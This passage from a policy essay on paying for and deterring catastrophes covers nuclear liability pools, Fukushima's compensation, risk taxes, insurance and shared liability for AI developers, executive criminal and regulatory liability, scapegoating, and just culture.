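| Congress | Whatever it decides | Unknown |

The industry would therefore pay about a third of the damage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), Congress has promised to consider further relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

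Victims would also have to wait. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, a cap that protects the owner's finances but limits the pool to about $2.3 billion a year. In the first year, the insurance and the pool together would provide less than 6% of the $50 billion, and the last regular payments would arrive in the seventh year.

To address the judgment-proof problem, every owner in the pool must show each year that it could make its payment, for example with a letter of credit or proof of sufficient cash flow. If an owner still doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property.

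Nobody has had to use the pool yet. The largest American payout followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the site's insurance. The episode shows that channelling can get money to people quickly after a modest accident, but not how it would perform after a huge one.

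American law weakens the scheme in two ways. Operators give up most of their legal defences only after a severe release of radiation. In other cases, three federal appeals courts protect a company that followed federal safety rules, while a fourth lets victims rely on state law. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026).

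The pool also leaves out reactors below 100 megawatts. The company NuScale has designed a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, which would produce 462 megawatts but need at most $74 million of insurance under current rules. The federal government would cover damage above that, up to $560 million, so the original public guarantee still applies to a kind of plant that some companies now want to build.

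### The international conventions

Many other countries with reactors belong to treaties with the same basic rules. The operator alone is liable, victims need not prove fault, and only the courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, can hear their claims. American law differs slightly in that victims can still hold a supplier liable, though the operator's cover pays the claim.

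| Treaty | Main membership | Minimum liability or cover for an accident | Further money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Paris Convention, with the Brussels supplement | Western Europe | €700 million | Governments raise the total to €1.5 billion |
| Revised Vienna Convention | Mainly central and eastern Europe, with members elsewhere | About $400 million, part of which the state may provide | None |
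| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | United States, Japan, Canada, India and others | About $400 million, part of which the state may provide | A fund to which all members contribute |

These are minimum amounts, and some members require much more. Germany, for example, kept unlimited liability and required operators to have €2.5 billion of financial security. But the treaty amounts are all far below the cost of a major disaster. The NRC estimates that the international fund would add at most about $57 million for an accident in the United States, which is roughly 0.1% of the $50 billion in the example.

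The treaties mainly help foreign victims by giving them a named defendant and a court that must hear their claims, both of which Chernobyl's victims abroad lacked. China and South Korea, which both have large nuclear industries, had joined none of the treaties by 2025.

### What Fukushima cost, and who paid

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Tens of thousands of people had to leave their homes. Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), solely liable, regardless of fault and without a cap. The law exempted operators in exceptional natural disasters, but the government's chief spokesman said TEPCO should not qualify, according to Electricity Forum's *TEPCO faces $25 billion in liabilities*.

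Victims therefore knew from the start whom to claim from. But in 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected their claims against the state for failing to order better defences. It held that such an order would probably not have prevented the accident, because the tsunami was so much larger than predicted. The same reasoning, known as the but-for test, would have given TEPCO a similar defence if victims had needed to prove that its carelessness caused the disaster.

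The money set aside in advance was far too small. By 24 August 2026, TEPCO had received 188.9 billion yen under the indemnity contracts it was required to hold and about 11.56 trillion yen in grants from a public body, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). The indemnity thus supplied 1.6% of the compensation money. TEPCO was still requesting grants each month as it paid more claims, and it made its 172nd request in August.

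The grants reach TEPCO by a roundabout route:

1. The government borrows from banks and provides bonds to the public body, as RNA News describes.
2. The public body gives TEPCO the money to compensate victims.
3. TEPCO and other Japanese electricity companies make yearly contributions, which go back to the government.
4. The companies recover much of this through electricity bills, so households that never bought power from TEPCO help to pay.

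Taxpayers cover the interest, which government auditors estimated at up to 218 billion yen (*Study: Interest on TEPCO loans to cost taxpayers 218 billion yen*). The auditors later said full repayment could take more than 40 years (Associated Press, 2022). The government also put one trillion yen of capital directly into TEPCO in July 2012 and took control of it (R&D World, *Japan utility gets $12.8B nuclear crisis bailout*, 2012).

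Compensation is only part of the cost. In 2013 the government expected the whole disaster to cost 11 trillion yen, including decontamination and dismantling the reactors. By late 2016 it expected 21.5 trillion yen (about $188 billion at the time), of which TEPCO was responsible for 15.9 trillion, according to Enerdata.

Without the public money, TEPCO would almost certainly have failed, and its bondholders had a legal claim on its assets ahead of the victims. Rescuing the company therefore helped the victims, but it also protected lenders and let shareholders keep their stake, though the stake had lost most of its value. Critics argued that lenders and shareholders should have lost more before electricity customers paid anything. It was left to the courts to decide separately whether TEPCO's executives should be held personally responsible.

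Channelling also protected the companies that had designed and built the reactors. In 2016 a Tokyo court dismissed a claim by nearly 4,000 people against General Electric, Hitachi and Toshiba. This protection gives suppliers less reason to worry about old designs, unless operators can hold them to account through their contracts.

### Is a cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap a subsidy. If the chance of the $50 billion accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, roughly the worldwide rate of major disasters so far (Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years), the damage above the cap costs the public an average of $3.4 million a year for each reactor. That is about three times the $1.1 million that a site with one reactor pays for its insurance, but less than 1% of revenue for a plant that sells $400 million of electricity a year. If the chance is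 1 in 100,000, as the industry might argue for modern American plants, the subsidy falls to $340,000 a year.

The owner's weak incentive to take care is more worrying. A safety measure that halved the 1 in 10,000 chance would save the public an expected $2.5 million a year. The owner's own charge after an accident is $166 million at most, so the measure would reduce its expected liability by only about $8,300 a year. The owner has a stronger reason to protect its plant. If the reactor were worth $5 billion to it, the measure would save it another $250,000 a year, though insurance on the plant would reduce this. Most of the pressure for safety therefore has to come from regulators and insurers, or from other owners who do not want to pay for somebody else's accident.

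Supporters of the cap reply that victims need money more than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. Without the cap, they argue, the industry would not have accepted the pool, and victims might wait years for less money. Fukushima supports part of this argument, since unlimited liability did not give the plant's operator enough assets to pay. But it doesn't show that the American cap is high enough. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for an accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger a separate set of payments. Damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion.

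Naming a single payer also doesn't require capping its liability. Legislators could keep one operator strictly liable, require as much insurance as the market can provide, and let victims claim the operator's remaining assets too. The strongest argument against this approach is that the operator may be needed to clean up the site and keep supplying electricity, as TEPCO was.

### A tax on the risk that no one can insure

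In *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser (2011) proposed a system to compensate victims and make companies take care. Before a company starts a dangerous activity such as deepwater drilling, the government names one responsible party. That party must show it has a minimum amount of assets and insurance. It is strictly liable for damage up to what it can pay, and it pays a yearly tax equal to the expected damage above that amount.

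Suppose a driller can pay $20 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $60 billion spill. Its tax is $40 million a year, a thousandth of the $40 billion it could not pay. If it halves the chance of a spill, its tax falls by $20 million and its expected liability by $10 million. The total saving of $30 million equals society's gain, so the driller adopts any measure that halves the risk and costs less than that.

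The main case was the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. BP led the project and owned 65% of the well, two partners owned the rest, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well. A federal judge took until 2014 to divide the blame, giving BP 67%, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3%.

Victims did not have to wait for that ruling, because federal law already made the holders of the drilling lease responsible for the spill. But the law also limited their liability for economic damage to $75 million, unless they had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP agreed not to rely on the limit, set up a $20 billion fund within two months, and later put its total bill, including fines and clean-up, at about $65 billion. BP could afford this because it was one of the richest companies in the world, but a smaller driller might have gone bankrupt. Viscusi and Zeckhauser wanted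 the minimum assets requirement so that compensation would not depend on which company had the accident.

The risk tax would work even if a catastrophe destroyed the courts, since the company pays before any catastrophe happens. But like punitive damages for near misses, it depends on an estimate of the risk. If the driller's true chance of a spill were 1 in 100, a tax based on 1 in 1,000 would be ten times too low. The tax also rewards safety only if the government notices when a company becomes safer and lowers its tax in response. Inspectors can judge the safety of valves and drilling methods reasonably well when they have seen them fail many times, but they have much less evidence about a new technology.

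### Can insurers make AI safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else pays for its accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. It can also make a company more careful if the insurer inspects it and charges more for dangerous behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers a framework for predicting which effect will be larger. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

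The result depends heavily on whether the premium changes with the risk. Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and could cause a $150 billion disaster, and a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of that disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%.

| Developer's position | Yearly value of the measure to the developer |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million |
| Insurance above the first $10 billion, with a premium that follows the risk | $150 million |
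| Insurance above the first $10 billion, with a fixed premium | $10 million |

In the middle row the developer gets the full benefit to society, because its premium falls by $140 million and its expected payments by $10 million. With a fixed premium, the developer is less careful than it would be with no insurance. A legislature that requires insurance without checking how insurers set premiums could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

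Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers already put pressure on a company because they can stop buying a product that harms them, but strangers who die in an epidemic have no such option. Company founders also tend to be overconfident about rare disasters, while insurers think about them as part of their job. Insurers can refuse to cover a careless company, pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, and lobby for stricter rules.

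Insurers do not always use these powers. Those competing for customers may charge too little, or settle for a questionnaire because a proper inspection would drive business away. Some have helped their customers hide information that could be used in court. Trout therefore prefers a specialised insurer with no competitors, ideally a mutual owned by the AI developers it insures. A law would require the largest developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes. It would also stop them from insuring through their own subsidiaries, since that would leave the risk with the developers.

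A single insurer could afford to employ experts and would have no competitors to undercut. But if it were a mutual, the companies it is supposed to discipline would own it, so it might be too lenient with all of them. It would also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. American nuclear insurers have set premiums with few serious accidents to go on, but after more than 60 years they offer only $500 million of coverage per site. That amount would cover 0.05% of a $1 trillion disaster.

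For now, much of the insurance industry is trying to avoid AI risk. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some insurers do sell specialised cover, mainly for ordinary business losses. Munich Re, for example, insures companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised, and Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, sells policies for losses from AI errors.

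The largest AI developers have found little insurance cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright suit by authors, and that harm was far short of a catastrophe. Standard American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but only because the Price-Anderson Act provides separate cover, and there is no similar scheme for the AI risks that insurers exclude.

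### Making rivals pay for each other

If insurers cannot cover a catastrophe, AI developers could cover one another. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the others should have to pay the rest. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He based the idea on the associations through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's customers.

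Suppose firm A causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay only $300 billion. Firms B and C share the remaining $700 billion. If B poses 60% of B and C's combined risk, it owes $420 billion and C owes $280 billion.

Friedman hopes this threat would make B and C watch A. Suppose A's yearly chance of causing the catastrophe is 0.1% and a safety measure at A would halve it.

| Firm | Payment if A causes the catastrophe | Yearly value of the measure to the firm |
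|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | $150 million |
| B | $420 billion | $210 million |
| C | $280 billion | $140 million |
| All three | $1 trillion | $500 million |

If the measure costs $400 million a year, A will not buy it alone, but all three would gain if B and C contributed enough. B and C might also share a safety technique with A for the same reason. Today B and C would owe nothing after an accident, so their only financial stake in whether A adopts the measure is the damage an accident could do to the industry's reputation.

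The nuclear industry offers some evidence that companies will inspect each other when an accident at one would hurt them all. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from other plants to inspect and grade each reactor. The operators mainly feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them. The payments they would owe under the Price-Anderson Act mattered much less. But electricity companies in different regions hardly competed, and AI developers have much more to lose by showing a rival how their systems work.

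**Moral hazard.** A may be less careful if B and C pay for part of its disaster. Friedman's main answer is that they pay nothing until A has run out of money, so A loses as much as it would without the scheme and its incentive stays the same. He thinks it may sometimes be better to keep A in business, for example if it is close to an important safety discovery, and suggests that the others could start paying earlier. That would weaken A's incentive considerably. If the others paid everything above $100 billion, A would keep $200 billion that it would otherwise have lost, and the measure would be worth only $50 million a year to it. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans that A must repay, but repayment can take a long time, as it has for TEPCO.

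Friedman's formula for riskiness also ignores how careful a firm is, because computing power, model size and revenue measure only its size. If B spent heavily on making its models safer, its share would stay at 60%, while a small, reckless firm would owe very little. Friedman compares the formula to the charges that American banks pay for deposit insurance, but bank regulators can also send in examiners to judge how well a bank is run. An AI formula would need similar inspections to reward care.

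**Antitrust.** B and C can do little about A unless the three can make agreements, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal and proposes an exemption to remove any doubt. The danger is that a safety agreement can also limit competition. If three developers agreed to delay their next models for six months of tests, they might prevent a disaster, but they could also charge more for their old models. They could also write safety standards that a new competitor could not afford to meet. Limiting the exemption to agreements that a regulator has approved and published would reduce this danger, but it would also bring back some of the official delay that Friedman hopes to avoid.

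**Ruin of the whole pool.** The example assumed that B and C could pay. Suppose instead that B has only $250 billion and C only $200 billion. Victims then receive $750 billion from the three firms rather than $300 billion, but all three firms go bankrupt. B can lose at most $250 billion from damage A causes, and C at most $200 billion, so the $400 million safety measure is worth only $375 million a year to the three firms together, and they reject it. Pooling the firms raises the amount of damage at which they become judgment-proof but does not remove that limit.

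The real position could be worse, because much of an AI company's value reflects investors' hopes for its future. A catastrophe at A would probably make investors doubt B and C too, especially if their models were built in similar ways, so the assets behind the scheme might disappear just when victims needed them. Nuclear operators face less of this danger, since they would still have electricity to sell.

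The insurance associations Friedman used as his model avoid ruining their members by limiting what each pays, typically to about 2% of its premiums a year. A similar limit would protect the AI pool but slow its payments. If B paid at most $20 billion a year, it would take 21 years to pay its $420 billion. Congress would then have to choose, as Japan did in 2011, between leaving victims to wait and lending the industry public money. If part of the money were collected in advance, through premiums or a risk tax, that part would not depend on the firms' wealth after a catastrophe, provided it was held where the same disaster could not wipe it out.

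## Holding executives personally liable

When a company pays for a disaster, the money comes from its shareholders and insurers, and the managers who took the risk may lose very little. Personal liability puts an executive's own money, career or liberty at stake. Neither a company nor an executive could pay for a catastrophe, so the purpose of personal liability is to deter people and to judge them publicly.

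### Why the ferry prosecution collapsed

In 1990 English prosecutors tried P&O European Ferries, the operator of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and seven of its employees for manslaughter. The judge had already ruled that a company could commit manslaughter. But under the identification doctrine then in force, the company was guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was also guilty. Prosecutors could not convict the company by adding together the small failings of a director, several managers and a captain.

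Prosecutors therefore had to show that a particular senior person had ignored an obvious and serious risk of a ferry sailing with its doors open. One of the company's other ferries had done so in 1983 without sinking, and managers had turned down captains' requests for warning lights. But witnesses from the industry testified that the danger had not seemed obvious to them. The judge told the jury to acquit the company and five of the employees, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two.

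The doctrine protected large companies much more than small ones. The owner of the haulage firm in the Bath lorry case ran the business himself, so his failings were easy to prove. The first company that an English court convicted of manslaughter, in 1994, was also small. It ran an activity centre, and four teenagers had drowned on one of its canoe trips. Former instructors had warned the managing director in writing about safety.

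The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need to find one guilty director. A company now commits the offence if the way it organises its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected, and if its senior managers played a substantial part in this. Prosecutors can therefore combine the failings of several managers. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

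The Act did not make those managers personally liable, and it bars prosecutors from charging them as accomplices. They can still face separate charges, such as manslaughter by gross negligence, but the prosecution must prove each person's guilt, as it did before the Act. Most of the companies convicted so far have been small. The first, convicted in 2011, had eight employees and was fined £385,000 after a trench collapsed and killed a young geologist.

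### Bankers after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis did damage worldwide, and many people wanted bankers imprisoned. American courts jailed only one senior Wall Street banker over it, Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, who was sentenced to 30 months in 2013 for hiding losses on mortgage bonds. Prosecutors convicted dozens of people from smaller banks. But they lost their first big Wall Street case in 2009, against two managers of failed Bear Stearns hedge funds, and after that they mostly settled with the banks themselves, which paid well over $100 billion.

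Iceland's three big banks failed within days of each other in October 2008. Its parliament set up a special prosecutor's office, led by Ólafur Hauksson, a small-town police chief with no ties to the banks. By 2016 the courts had convicted more than two dozen people, including the former chief executives of Kaupthing and Landsbanki. Kaupthing's chief executive was sentenced to five and a half years in prison for his part in secretly lending a Qatari investor the money to buy 5% of the bank's shares, which made the bank look healthier than it was.

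Iceland's results suggest that prosecutors can convict a bank's top executives if they have the staff and the political support. Prosecution was easier there, though, because the country had about 320,000 people and its big banks had already failed, so nobody could argue that a trial might bring one down.

Even in Iceland, the convicted bankers had mostly manipulated share prices or broken their banks' own lending rules. Nobody went to prison for letting the banks grow to about ten times the size of the economy. The former prime minister, Geir Haarde, stood trial in 2012 for neglecting the danger. The court convicted him only of failing to hold cabinet meetings about it and imposed no punishment.

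So in both countries, the criminal law punished dishonesty far more readily than recklessness. Britain has since made it a crime for a senior banker to take a decision that causes the bank to fail, if the banker knew the decision might do so and behaved far worse than a reasonable person in that position would have. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Prosecutors do not appear to have used the law since it took effect in 2016.

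### Liable because of the job

In American food and drug law, prosecutors can convict an executive without proving that the executive acted dishonestly or even knew of the violation. The leading case concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. They wrote to Park about Baltimore, and when they returned in March 1972 the rodents were still there. Park said he had given the matter to staff he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

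The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must show that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. The executive can answer that he was powerless to prevent it. That defence was weak for Park, because he had already learned from rodents at the Philadelphia warehouse that he could not rely on his staff to keep them out.

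Penalties under the doctrine are usually light, since a first offence carries at most a year in prison. In 2007, three executives of Purdue Frederick, a company affiliated with the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug. They paid $34.5 million between them and avoided prison. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, whose egg business had caused a salmonella outbreak.

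But prosecutors could charge Park without waiting for anyone to fall ill, which makes the doctrine interesting for rare disasters. In the earlier example, a $500 billion company could spend $2 billion a year on a safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. Suppose the chief executive owns 0.1% of the company, so the measure costs her $2 million a year. A catastrophe would wipe out her $500 million of shares, and she would pay $100 million more to avoid the prison term that would follow. Halving the risk is worth 0.1% of that $600 million to her, or $600,000 a year, so she rejects the measure.

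Now suppose an inspector has a one-in-ten chance each year of finding that the measure is missing, and could then have her banned from the industry, which would cost her $30 million. Her expected loss from skipping the measure is then $3 million a year, which is enough to change her decision. A ban is a much smaller punishment than losing everything in a catastrophe, but skipping the measure is a hundred times more likely to get her banned than to cause a catastrophe.

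### A named banker for every task

Britain's Senior Managers Regime also assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards recommended it after finding an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility" at the banks, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Committees had made so many of the important decisions that regulators could rarely hold any individual responsible for a failure.

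The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business she answers for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can punish her if she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Legislators originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably. Parliament dropped that plan before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that a manager did not act reasonably.

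Regulators have punished few people under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR). By 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers and reported one fine on an individual. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*.

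A later freedom of information reply, the FCA's *Reference Case Number*, gives outcomes for 30 investigations of senior managers that closed between 2022 and 2024. Two ended in a fine or public censure, 28 ended in no formal action, and none led to a ban. The FCA had another 23 open, out of 336 investigations into individuals of all kinds earlier that year, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024). Mondaq (2025) reports that FCA investigations that closed in 2023/24 had lasted an average of 42 months.

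The other banking regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), brought the case closest to a failure of risk management. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not checking properly whether the supplier was ready. His statement of responsibilities presumably made him easy to identify, but he was the only executive the PRA fined.

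### Does it make bankers more careful?

Punishments may be rare because managers now behave well, or because regulators cannot prove misconduct. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have good reason to praise their regulator's rules when the regulator asks.

Better evidence comes from New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when managers could lose their own money if their bank failed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines the effect of new laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more, rolled over doubtful loans more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The difference was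 largest where the wife's family was rich.

The study shows that bankers take more risk when they have less to lose. It cannot show that an occasional fine under the modern regime discourages risk-taking in the same way, since £81,620 is a small part of what most senior bankers own.

The British government and regulators now aim to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The first reforms followed consultations in 2025 and mostly took effect on 24 April 2026. Firms now have up to six months to tell regulators about changes to a manager's statement of responsibilities, and if it changes several times in that period, they need to send only the latest version (HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026)).

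In October 2026 the regulators proposed going further:

- Firms would no longer have to certify each year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. The whole regime covers about 139,000 people, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).
- Firms would keep up-to-date statements of responsibilities but would not have to send revised ones to regulators.
- Firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of asking for its approval. These include the head of internal audit and the chair of the board's risk committee, as A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification* (2026) describes.

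The FCA estimates that compliance costs firms £434.5 million a year and expects the changes to cut this by about 53%. The changes depend on a bill that was still in the House of Commons on 27 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026). The regulators expect to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 (Travers Smith, *FCA SMCR Review*, 2026).

Most of these changes keep the central idea intact, because managers whose appointments need only a notification would still have the same duties. Paperwork about 139,000 people may also do little to prevent a large failure. The change to the statements is more concerning, because a document that a regulator already holds is better evidence of who was in charge than one that a firm produces after a disaster, when its managers have a reason to dispute it. An outside check is also more valuable for the appointments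 of the people who run internal audit and the risk committee than for most others, because they are supposed to challenge the chief executive.

### Could TEPCO's executives have foreseen the tsunami?

In 2002 a Japanese government research body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used this assessment to calculate that waves of more than 15 metres could reach the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, did not order new defences. He asked for an engineering society to study the assessment first. The study was unfinished when the tsunami came in March 2011.

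Prosecutors decided not to charge anyone. But in Japan a panel of citizens can overrule them, and one voted twice to prosecute Muto, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and the former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro. Court-appointed lawyers charged them in 2016 with professional negligence causing death and injury. The victims included 44 patients who died after a hospital evacuation, according to *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC.

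The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. It doubted that the 2002 assessment was "objectively reliable", and it reasoned that they could have been sure of preventing the accident only by shutting the plant down, a step so drastic that it required a stronger warning than they had. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.

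Unlike the criminal case, the civil case initially succeeded. TEPCO's shareholders asked the company's auditors to sue its former directors, and when the auditors did not, the shareholders sued in 2012 on the company's behalf. Any damages would go to TEPCO, not directly to people who had lost their homes. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay 13.321 trillion yen: the three from the criminal case and the former president, Masataka Shimizu. Fortune (2022) reports that the court cleared a fifth, Akio Komori. He had joined the board only in 2010, too late for new defences to be ready before the disaster.

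That court thought the 2002 assessment, whose credibility had been the main point of dispute, was credible enough to require action (Johnston, 2022, *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima*). The judges also had a more modest precaution in mind than a shutdown. TEPCO could have made important rooms watertight in about two years, as it had already done in parts of the plant (The Asahi Shimbun, 2022, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*). Less than a month earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected victims' claims against the state, holding that better defences would probably not have stopped the flood.

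On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. Presiding Judge Toshikazu Kino found that the tsunami had not been foreseeable (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The court also dismissed the shareholders' own appeal for 22 trillion yen (TerraDaily). Katsumata's heirs had replaced him as defendants, and the shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, said he would appeal to the Supreme Court (Nuclear Engineering International). The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled by March 2026, when *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) still gave the High Court's decision as the outcome.

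The courts disagreed mainly about how good a warning has to be before an executive must act on it. Kawai complained that under the 2025 ruling nobody can be liable for neglecting safety, since earthquakes and tsunamis are still impossible to predict (MarketBeat). This goes too far, because a better-supported assessment might have persuaded the judges. But the difficulty is real, because the evidence about rare disasters is nearly always disputed.

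A court could ask whether the warning justified a particular precaution. The 2002 assessment implied roughly a 6% chance in 30 years of a major tsunami earthquake off any given stretch of the coast, or about 0.2% a year. The government later put the cost of the disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, so the expected loss was about 43 billion yen a year if such an earthquake would have caused an accident of that size. An executive who gave the assessment only a one-in-ten chance of being right should still have put the expected loss at about 4 billion yen a year. That would justify extensive waterproofing, though probably not closing the plant. On this approach, the 2019 court may have been right to reject a duty to shut down, and the 2022 court may have been right to find a duty to waterproof.

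Judges also review such decisions knowing that the wave came. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Of those who judged the question in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. When others judged the same decision after learning that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent to leave it out. A demanding test of foreseeability protects executives from this bias, but it also excuses some who should have acted.

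The award would hardly have helped TEPCO, whichever court was right. If each of the four defendants had been worth a billion yen, the company would have recovered 0.03% of the award.

### Scapegoats

A court can also punish the wrong people after a disaster. In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes worried residents of the Italian city of L'Aquila. Six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, met there on 31 March to discuss them. De Bernardinis told a television reporter, without a sound scientific basis, that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. He also agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later a larger earthquake killed 309 people.

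In 2012 a judge convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. The judge reasoned that they had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people who would otherwise have slept outdoors, as many families there traditionally did after a tremor. Much of the foreign press wrongly reported that Italy was jailing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction because he had given the public the false reassurance, but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld the ruling in 2015.

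The final result seems reasonable, but the scientists had spent years facing prison over an interview someone else gave. The verdict may also have made officials more cautious than the evidence justified. In January 2013 they warned people in part of Tuscany of a possible earthquake, and thousands spent the night outside, but no earthquake came. Some false alarms are worth having, but people start to ignore warnings after hearing many false ones.

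The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related injustice in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The control room staff received much of the early blame, although the instruments had misled them about a stuck valve.

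A later case fits her idea well. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was in control. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but the people who had decided to rely on one driver to stay alert during a monotonous task faced no charges.

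Rules that name a senior executive in advance partly address this problem by moving blame up the organisation. But they can create a new crumple zone if the company names someone with too little power. A head of safety who cannot delay a product or spend money without permission would be convenient to punish. The *Park* doctrine handles this better than liability based on job title alone, because it requires prosecutors to show that the executive had the authority to prevent the violation.

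### Protecting honest mistakes

The most serious objection to punishment is that people who fear it hide their errors, and then nobody can fix the cause. In a study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson (1996) found that those with more supportive nurse managers recorded more medication errors. This is probably because nurses there felt able to admit them, but eight units is a very small sample.

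In 2001 Denmark changed its law to let air traffic controllers report their mistakes in confidence and without punishment, and made it an offence not to report them. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of the new reports concerned minor events, but reports of aircraft getting too close together also roughly tripled. Flying is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous, so controllers had probably been leaving many of these incidents unreported.

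The Danish law did not protect controllers who had been grossly negligent or had caused harm on purpose. Safety specialists call this approach a just culture, and European Union law now requires it in aviation. An organisation does not punish staff for mistakes that a person with the same training could easily have made, but does punish recklessness and deliberate violations. To tell the two apart, investigators can ask whether a competent colleague might have done the same thing in that position. This test is weak when everyone in a company ignores a rule, because a competent colleague would ignore it too. Sidney Dekker, a professor of human factors and safety, also objects that people decide where the line between error and recklessness falls, so it matters a great deal who draws it.

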